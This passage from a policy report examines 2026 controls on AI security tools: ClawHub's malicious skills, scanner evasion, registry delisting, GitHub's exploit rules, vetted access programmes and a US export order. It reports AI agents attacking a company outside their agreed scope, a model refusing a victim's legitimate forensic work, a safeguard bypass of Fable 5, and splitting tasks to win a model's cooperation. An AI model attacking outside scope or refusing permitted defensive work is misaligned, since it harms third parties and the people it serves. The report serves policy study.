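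| Misuse against others | Covered only by the ban on illegal content | Bans tools for bypassing logins, taking over accounts and stealing sessions, among others |
| Harm to the installer | Bans malware whatever the intention | Bans hidden requirements and disguised installation commands; users can report malicious listings |
| Checks | Maintainers act by hand, often after a complaint | Automated scans, user reports and staff review |
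| After a violation | Entry marked "deleted" but still readable | Staff can hide or delete the listing, block downloads and ban the publisher |

The rule depends partly on whether a tool preserves evidence and asks for approval, but also on how the tool is "framed", and its author controls that wording.

### The malicious skills of early 2026

ClawHub's first crisis involved malicious skills, not penetration testing. In late January 2026, Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that 335 of them came from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

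The attackers disguised the skills as useful products such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube tools. In the documentation, they told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software couldn't open. On a Mac, users had to paste a command into the terminal, and it downloaded a program that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Criminals could rent this program for roughly $500 to $1,000 a month. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a fake prerequisite in 86.3% of them.

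Attackers could do this easily, because a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The paper also reports a much larger count by the security company Antiy, which attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi later raised its own count to 824, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA. Two other audits, *ClawdPwned* and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), produced very different totals.

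| Count | Date | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Late January 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 49 | 2,556 | 1.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April 2026 | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |
| ClawHub's automated review, in Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |

Growth and removals explain some of the decline in the last column, but not the gap between the first two rows, which cover registries of nearly the same size. The counts also depend on how each source defines a malicious skill and treats duplicates. The *ClawdPwned* count includes a skill that manipulates Reddit votes through many accounts, which mainly harms people other than its user. *Technical Report* (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills, counting a skill again each time an attacker republished it under another name. The last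 row records an AI model's verdicts, not human judgements. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how much malware ClawHub has contained.

### The response and the copies on GitHub

ClawHub began sending new skills to the scanning service VirusTotal and later added its own review, ClawScan. Attackers adapted within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills with no malicious code in them. Each included instructions to download a required program from a convincing website that contained the malware. ClawHub could do little about someone else's website, but the hosting company, Vercel, took it down.

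When Unit 42 studied ClawHub between February and May, it still found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. In one, the author had added 22 megabytes of filler to a file so that scanners would skip it as too large. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills with SkillSpector, a tool that examines their instructions and the permissions they request.

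Removal from the registry eventually worked well. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits* were still identifiable through ClawHub, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious.

When staff removed a malicious skill from ClawHub, they left it in OpenClaw's public GitHub archive of the registry's skills. OpenSourceMalware raised this with OpenClaw several times in early 2026. People were copying the whole archive for their own use, so they received malware that ClawHub had already withdrawn.

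The archive became inaccessible some time between March and June. Xiong and Zhang still have the copy they made on 20 March, and anyone else who copied it in time can keep theirs. But the closure hindered new research, because outsiders had used the archive to study what ClawHub distributed. *HarmfulSkillBench* and *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* both relied on it.

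### What malware scanning can't tell a registry

ClawHub is well placed to protect people who install skills, because the victims of a malicious skill get it from the registry. If staff remove the skill in time, those people are safe from it. Defenders also lose almost nothing when it is removed, since no honest user wants a password stealer. In the terms used earlier, *d* is close to zero, so even an imperfect scanner can be highly selective.

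When an intruder uses a security skill to attack a company, the company itself never visits ClawHub. The registry can protect it only by making the skill harder to get, and the intruder has other sources. Malware scanning doesn't help much either, because an attack tool that works as described has no hidden behaviour to find.

The scanners aren't very dependable even at their own task. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the skills flagged by any of ClawHub's three scanners were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, but SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector mostly warned about broad powers and poor disclosure, which are common in legitimate skills.

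Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners with two experienced reviewers, who labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. The skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could verify exactly, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers were also told that a sensitive capability alone did not justify a flag. Even if a scanner matched their labels perfectly, ClawHub would therefore learn little from it about which honest tools an attacker might use.

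Some research on malicious skills deliberately leaves out skills that a user installs in order to harm someone else. The *OpenSkillRisk* benchmark excludes skills whose stated task is openly offensive and those that are merely dual-use. Jiang and colleagues did study skills installed to harm others. They had an AI model score 98,440 skills against the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. It rated 8.84% of ClawHub's skills harmful, compared with 3.49% at Skills.Rest, another large registry.

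Most of these skills are not attack tools, because the definition also covers fraud, spam and financial advice without human review. Cyber attacks were still the largest category across the two registries, with 1,134 cases. In a sample of 500 skills with middling to high scores, about a quarter of those the model rated harmful were false alarms. After the researchers reported their findings, the registries removed some of the skills.

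ClawHub's reviewers can act against a skill because of its purpose as well as because it contains malware. Koc and colleagues describe a browser skill that openly advertised ways around CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. The skill did what its author promised, but ClawHub's automated review rated it malicious because its purpose was abusive. That purpose was easy to identify because the author had stated it. Koc and colleagues compare the rating to antivirus companies' practice of classifying hacking tools as unwanted software even when the person installing them is not the victim.

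### One password audit, two descriptions

Suppose someone writes a skill that tests passwords. Computers usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that nobody can directly reverse. The skill takes a file of hashes, runs a program that scrambles likely passwords the same way, and reports any matches. The author could describe it as a tool for defenders or for attackers.

| | For an administrator | For an intruder |
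|---|---|---|
| Description | Find weak passwords on systems you are authorised to test | Recover passwords from a server you have broken into |
| Input | Hashes exported from the company's server | Hashes stolen from the company's server |
| Method | Try common and leaked passwords | Try common and leaked passwords |
| Report | Accounts that need a new password | Accounts you can log in to |

ClawHub would probably accept the first version, especially if the skill asked for approval before it started and kept a log. The second version breaks the ban on taking over accounts. A strict reviewer might still hesitate over the first, because the rules on surveillance forbid the "use of leaked data or breach dumps". Security staff have good reason to use lists of leaked passwords, since attackers try those passwords first.

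The intruder can install the first version. The skill can't verify where the hashes came from, and if it prompts him to confirm that the owner has approved the audit, he can answer yes. He can also delete the line that creates a log. He doesn't need to know how to program to do this, because the instructions are in plain English.

The publisher of the second version can also try again. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that the owner of a blocked skill can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Honest publishers need this process because scanners make so many mistakes, but it also helps a dishonest publisher find out which words to change. An automated reviewer may not notice that the method is the same. The model that Jiang and colleagues used, for instance, read only each skill's name, description and section headings.

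A rule about framing therefore mainly filters listings by their wording. It does have some effect on users, because it keeps out listings that advertise crime to people looking for it, and some publishers won't bother to rewrite theirs. But an intruder who searches for "password audit" still gets the same tool as an administrator.

The approved wording could even make an attacker's AI model more likely to comply. Jiang and colleagues gave six models harmful tasks and scored how harmful the responses were. The average score rose from 0.27 without a skill to 0.47 when the matching harmful skill was installed. It reached 0.76 when the user asked for a plan to carry out the skill's purpose without stating the harmful task. The experiment didn't test whether a claim of authorisation makes models more compliant, but the attackers who used Cairn evidently thought one was worth including. If they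 were right, a registry that requires this wording supplies attackers with a claim that makes their models more compliant.

A rule about what a skill does would be somewhat better. An administrator needs to know which accounts have weak passwords but usually doesn't need to see the passwords, so a registry could require the skill to report only the account names. The intruder would then have to change the skill before it was any use to him. If the skill is a text file, that might take a minute, so this rule too would work properly only on a hosted service whose code he couldn't edit.

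### GitHub's exploit policy

GitHub faced a similar question in 2021. The site hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, including Metasploit and many of the skills and MCP servers that registries list. That March, a Vietnamese security researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code there that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released patches about a week earlier, but attackers were breaking into thousands of unpatched servers.

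GitHub removed the code within hours, saying its rules did not allow exploit code for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively using. Many security researchers were angry, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security company TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had taken down research on its own product after the patch was out. Others noted that GitHub still hosted exploits for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, defended the removal because so many servers were still unpatched.

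In April GitHub published a draft of new rules for comment. The final version, in June, explicitly allowed dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. GitHub said it would assume that such projects had good intentions. It banned using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. An attacker may not, for example, use GitHub as the server from which infected computers download malware.

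The rules also let GitHub restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site to deliver the project's code in an ongoing attack. GitHub would usually require visitors to log in, would remove the project only as a last resort, and would let the owner appeal.

GitHub can often tell when this policy applies, because its staff can see thousands of infected computers fetching the same file, even though they can't know why someone downloads an exploit. Requiring a login is also fairly selective in that situation, since it breaks malware that downloads the file automatically but still lets a researcher sign in and get it. The restriction matters most in the first days of an attack, when every day of delay gives defenders more time to patch.

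It does much less against an attacker who downloads the code once and runs it from his own server, as the operators of Cairn did. GitHub accepted that limit. Its revised policy protects researchers from arbitrary removals and stops attackers from using GitHub as part of an attack, but it doesn't try to keep exploits away from them.

ClawHub and the MCP Registry could adopt the same distinction by banning malware and the use of either registry to run an attack, while explicitly allowing working security tools. Penetration testers would then no longer have to guess what "hacking tools" means. But the registries would lose one reason to refuse tools that are openly promoted for abuse, such as the browser skill, unless they kept a separate ban on promoting abuse.

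### What delisting can do

If a registry removes a working attack tool, the most immediate effect is that the tool becomes harder to find. People choose from what a catalogue shows them, and an agent that searches for its own skills finds only what its registries list. Xiong and Zhang found that a tenth of ClawHub's listings had received 47% of its 62 million downloads. Removing a popular listing could therefore affect many more users than removing an obscure one, although the operators of ClawHavoc showed that publishers can inflate download counts.

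Refusing to list a tool mostly affects people who don't know what they are looking for. A beginner who wants to break into an account might give up if a search returns nothing useful. The attackers who used Cairn brought their own pack of exploitation skills, so registry listings didn't matter to them. The JadePuffer case suggests that beginners with capable agents can do real damage, so stopping some of them would be worthwhile, but nobody has measured how many give up.

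Refusing to list a tool only slightly hinders anyone who already knows its name. Kali's users install its MCP server from Kali's own repository, and Villager was on PyPI. An attacker can also ask a model to write a skill, since many skills are only a page or two of instructions. Koc and colleagues report that the median SKILL.md that ClawHub rated clean was under 4,000 characters.

Delisting also withdraws an endorsement, which probably affects defenders more than attackers. A company may let its staff install only the servers in its private subregistry, and whoever compiles that list is likely to start from well-known catalogues. If those catalogues drop a penetration-testing server, the company's security team may have to argue for an exception or do without it, while an intruder can use it without anyone's approval. If a working tool is freely available elsewhere, delisting it could easily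 stop a larger share of defenders than attackers, which would put delisting's selectivity below one.

That is a reason for registries to focus on malware and to label security tools clearly instead of removing them. A label such as "can attack other systems" would warn an administrator who didn't expect that, without preventing a tester from using the tool.

ClawHub and the MCP Registry check who publishes an entry but not why someone downloads it. Jiang and colleagues review the purpose of each request for the collection of 200 harmful skills they released, which they restrict to research. They also left out the skills' scripts.

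## Vetted access to AI models built for security work

Unlike the operator of a registry, who can't see what people do with a tool, a company that hosts an AI model can see every request. Unless someone steals the model's parameters, a user who loses access also has no copy to run, whereas they could keep using a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike.

The choice of model also matters more than it used to. Happe and colleagues note that until recently autonomous penetration testing required the most advanced hosted models, because smaller ones that people could run themselves weren't good enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's hosted models improved their score on capture-the-flag challenges, a standard hacking exercise, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. Anyone can download a harness like Cairn, but models good enough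 to drive it are scarce. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began supplying their strongest security capabilities only to selected defenders.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human direction. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

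Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it on their own systems and on open-source code. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It said it would need better safeguards against dangerous outputs before releasing models of this class widely.

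In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access.

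Glasswing ran alongside the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful models for vetted professionals. In October, Anthropic merged the two. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's public models block most cyber work, while members of the merged programme get its most capable models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's support pages and a Korean news report, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), describe three tiers.

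| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier is for |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers | Running a security centre, analysing vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with API or Enterprise accounts | Penetration testing and simulated attacks, but not work that could cause large-scale damage |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations with API or Enterprise accounts | Testing the protections of power grids, flight operations, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks |

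Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access automatically. According to 정, Anthropic and the US government vet new applicants together. Members give up some privacy in exchange for access. In July, Anthropic already required customers in the older verification programme to let it retain their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes members of the October programme as accepting closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

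### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals much earlier. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and by the time it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to the summary *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated online check. In May the company launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products and services that includes vetted access.

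Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders for tasks such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits or simulating attacks.

OpenAI restricts its models with filters that screen requests and with training that makes them refuse some requests. The Blue tier gives users a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, without the filters. The Red tier gives them a model that OpenAI has also trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the difference with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

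| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier Red model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the test consisted of requests that Sol itself usually refuses. Blue helps with more routine defensive work that the filters block by mistake.

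The percentages measure willingness, not skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on some of OpenAI's skill tests, but Sol was better at finding flaws and writing them up, and at turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit within the usual limit on steps. So in August, vetting mainly determined what the model would agree to do. An attacker who could talk the ordinary model into cooperating would have gained much of the same ability, and the group that misused Claude Code in 2025 had shown that splitting up a harmful job could get a model to cooperate.

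Both tiers are open to approved individuals and organisations. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal statements about how they use the models, and restricts and monitors that use. Since 1 September individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account much harder to steal. Fortra's experience with Cobalt Strike shows why this matters. Some of the illegitimate copies that investigators traced had come from real customers who had lost control of them. OpenAI can close a stolen account as soon as it notices the theft, whereas Fortra had to track down servers around the world.

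### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and initially gave it only to selected Daybreak Red customers. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, Riley (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, the top level of its risk scale, while it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. By default, customers' software can reach the model only from approved networks. In *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, Johnson (2026) describes stricter identity checks, more frequent contact between the model and OpenAI when someone requests high-risk work, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

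That last measure deals with the danger that an honest tester's agent may attack something outside the agreed test, which vetting customers can't prevent. OpenAI's own models did this when they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI therefore built an evaluation that gives the model a hard task, surrounds it with other services that are easy to break into, and counts an attack on any of those services as a violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber committed a violation in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added instructions to stay within scope, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

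This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident that inspired the test, so the result may not carry over to other situations that could lead the model to break the rules. Even at a violation rate of 0.07%, 10,000 runs would produce about seven violations.

Experts disagree about how much more capability vetted customers get. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats its general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The AI security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests.

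### Choosing the defenders

The policy researchers who proposed differential access in 2025 would choose defenders by two measures. One is maturity, meaning how well an organisation can use a powerful tool securely. The other is criticality, meaning how much society or other organisations depend on it. The researchers describe three types of defender:

- Keystone defenders are capable organisations whose work protects many others. A company that maintains a widely used operating system would be one.
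- Low-maturity critical actors matter a great deal but lack the staff or skills to use such tools safely. A small water utility would fit.
- Lower-criticality force multipliers are less essential themselves but can improve the security of others, as an independent researcher might.

The proposal also includes four example schemes. The programmes of 2026 match some of them closely.

| Proposed scheme | Nearest programme in 2026 | Main difference |
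|---|---|---|
| A small, trusted group of keystone defenders experiments with new capabilities | Project Glasswing | Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations within two months |
| Many security researchers get monitored access to dual-use abilities such as writing exploits | Daybreak Red | Anthropic lets individuals apply only for its defensive tier |
| Start-ups and established vendors get early access and financial incentives to protect critical infrastructure | OpenAI's Daybreak credits and Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | The companies mostly help the operators of infrastructure directly |
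| The owner keeps a powerful system to itself and runs simulated attacks for others | Anthropic's scanning services | The services examine code instead of simulating an attack by a state |

Glasswing began with large software companies, the easiest type of organisation to choose because they have security teams and a flaw they fix can protect all their users. But this left out most of the organisations that criminals attack. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects they rely on have no comparable budgets. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

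Both companies have tried to reach these groups with subsidies and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects that ask for them and a programme that sends engineers to organisations running equipment such as power grids.

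A scan may suit a low-maturity defender better than access to the model. With a scan, the staff of a small utility don't have to learn to control a hacking agent, and the supplier doesn't have to trust them with one. In August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, inside its code scanner, Claude Security. A scanner is still dual-use, because a dishonest customer could scan someone else's open-source code and exploit the flaws it found. Anthropic's free service largely avoids this by scanning a project only when its maintainers request it.

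Money alone doesn't get defenders outside the United States access to these models. American suppliers decide whom to admit, sometimes with their government's help. The first Glasswing partners were overwhelmingly American, and even the June expansion reached organisations in only 15 or so countries. A hospital in a country with poor relations with the United States may run the same software and face the same attackers as an American one, yet have little hope of approval.

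### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. This nearly twentyfold rise came in the month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the total doesn't show how many of the fixes began with an AI model.

Most other figures count flaws that defenders have found, which is an earlier step. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. According to 정, the total for April to July was over 129,000 of all kinds, including 33,000 that Anthropic classed as high-risk.

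Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox. They also produced working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account complete control of a machine. Johnson reports that the owners had patched everything by the announcement, while Riley says only that Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

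OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, shows more clearly what happens after discovery. Experts from the security company Trail of Bits check the models' findings before they reach maintainers. The programme has produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches across 65 projects. Maintainers have accepted 458 of the patches, a good rate of about 69%, but that is only about one accepted patch for every four findings. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and others are probably still awaiting review.

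Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Glasswing in October. Its partners had found many flaws, but the company said it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". In June it had identified checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

### A refusal at Hugging Face

Restricting models can also hinder defenders. In July, Hugging Face staff asked a commercial AI model to help with forensic work after OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems. The model refused, so they used an open-weight model instead.

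An investigator has to show the model what the intruder left behind, such as exploit code and commands, and ask how it works. Someone preparing an attack might ask the same thing, and a safeguard based only on the text of a request can't distinguish the two. In this case, the safeguard hindered the victim after the attacking agents had already finished.

Vetting can separate the two because it adds information that the text lacks. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue for incident response, among other uses. But a company has to be approved before the emergency, since it can't wait for an identity check while an intruder is in its network. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises organisations to apply in advance and practise analysing logs and malware with the model.

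Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face was better placed than most to find a substitute, because its business is hosting AI models. A hospital with a small IT department would probably have had to do the work by hand or hire someone.

The open-weight model was useful to Hugging Face because no supplier could refuse the work, which is also why such models are useful to attackers. An open-weight model can also be safer for a victim whose logs contain passwords and customers' data, because investigators can run it on their own machines. A general restriction on open-weight models would have taken this option away from defenders as well as attackers.

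### How long a head start lasts

Brockman's case for vetted access is that defenders have a "window" in which they can find and fix old flaws before attackers have equally good models. OpenAI began restricting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders earlier in 2026 to give them this advantage. Brockman wrote that by the summer, companies had released open-weight models with cyber capabilities "only a few months behind the frontier". Anthropic estimated in June that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

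When defenders have only a short lead, slow vetting can use up most of it. Suppose a freely available model takes six months to catch up with Mythos Preview. A partner admitted on 7 April then has six months to prepare, and one admitted on 2 June has about four. For an organisation that joins Anthropic's programme in October, Mythos Preview provides no lead over attackers who use the open model. That organisation does get a newer model from Anthropic, so the advantage can continue as long as developers stay ahead and approve defenders quickly.

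The restriction also becomes less selective as open-weight models catch up. Suppose vetting initially keeps a model from 90% of attackers and 10% of defenders, for a selectivity of 9. If an equally good open-weight model appears and 90% of the blocked attackers switch to it, the restriction stops only 9% of attackers, and its selectivity falls to 0.9 if no excluded defenders switch. If half of them do, selectivity rises to 1.8, but the restriction then has little effect on either side. A developer that keeps the same vetting after open models have caught up mostly inconveniences its own customers.

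A temporary lead could still have lasting benefits, because a flaw stays fixed once everyone has patched it. Brockman also expects AI to write much more secure code and to prove mathematically that some programs lack certain kinds of flaw. If so, attackers who eventually get a comparable model will find fewer flaws to exploit.

The Linux results make it harder to be confident about this. In November researchers exploited more than five times as many kernel flaws as they had in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers and security experts had inspected this code for years, yet a stronger model found hundreds of unknown flaws. Patching everything one model finds may therefore give little protection against its successor. Fixes also take time to reach machines. A browser can update itself in days, but the operator of a power station may have to wait for planned maintenance.

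Small organisations may need the restricted models less than this suggests. Brockman asked the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to examine his personal website, and within about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including settings that let other people forge emails from his address. It then fixed them in about an hour. Many organisations have similar basic weaknesses. They could fix these with a public model while larger companies use the restricted models on the software that everyone shares. But most owners of small websites know less about computers than Brockman does, so they may need help to use even a public model safely.

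### Private companies as gatekeepers

The developers of these models decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and they have a financial interest in that decision. Shao reports that OpenAI regards security as an important way to gain more business customers, in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to reach $51.3 billion in 2026. An independent researcher or a rival security company may be as trustworthy as a large customer but less attractive to admit.

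Vetted users also reveal a lot to their supplier. In October OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users feared they would help train a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of having their work used for training, and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Customers cannot easily confirm this.

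The July breach weakens the companies' claim to be best placed to decide who can be trusted with these models. OpenAI was checking its customers' identities while its own agents attacked another company. A programme that vets only outsiders provides no independent supervision of the developer's own staff and experiments.

A major advantage of private control is speed. In 2012 the US government could not arrange selective access to the bird flu papers in time. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations and gave them access to Mythos Preview without waiting for an international agreement. The developer also has to be involved in enforcement, because it runs the servers and sees the requests.

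Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with government and industry members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could publish the admission criteria, hear appeals from rejected applicants and check how suppliers use the data they collect, while the companies continued to run the models. OpenAI has already let US and UK government evaluators test GPT-5.4-Cyber and its safeguards, though testing a model is different from reviewing who gets access to it.

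Government involvement also creates risks for defenders, particularly foreign ones. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, which showed customers that the developer's approval did not guarantee access.

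## The June 2026 US export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

### From a voluntary framework to a licence

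Ten days before the export order, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), his executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to need special care. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. The executive order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate.

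Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the agencies had built the framework. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters on cyber requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

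Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

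Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
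|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Trusted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government-approved list |
| 1 July | The general public | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### A letter addressed to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first, though it did both with its 2015 proposal on intrusion software. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China, but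 a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground matches the stated fear of use by foreign intelligence, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian hospital.

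Critics accused the administration of circumventing its own executive order, which they read as disclaiming any mandatory licensing. The disclaimer states only that nothing in the section on the voluntary framework authorises a licence requirement, so it does not affect other laws. It does not settle whether export law allowed the export order.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model runs on a server and only the answer is sent to Canada, not the model's parameters, or weights. An export licence requirement therefore makes sense only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

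Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against treating access to a model as an export. Under the rule that worried university laboratories in 2015, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if there is a "release" of the technology or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau took the same view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

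The government has two main replies. The first is that access could, over time, transfer part of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The weakness of this reply is that the rules exclude finished programs from this kind of export, even though people can reconstruct source code from them.

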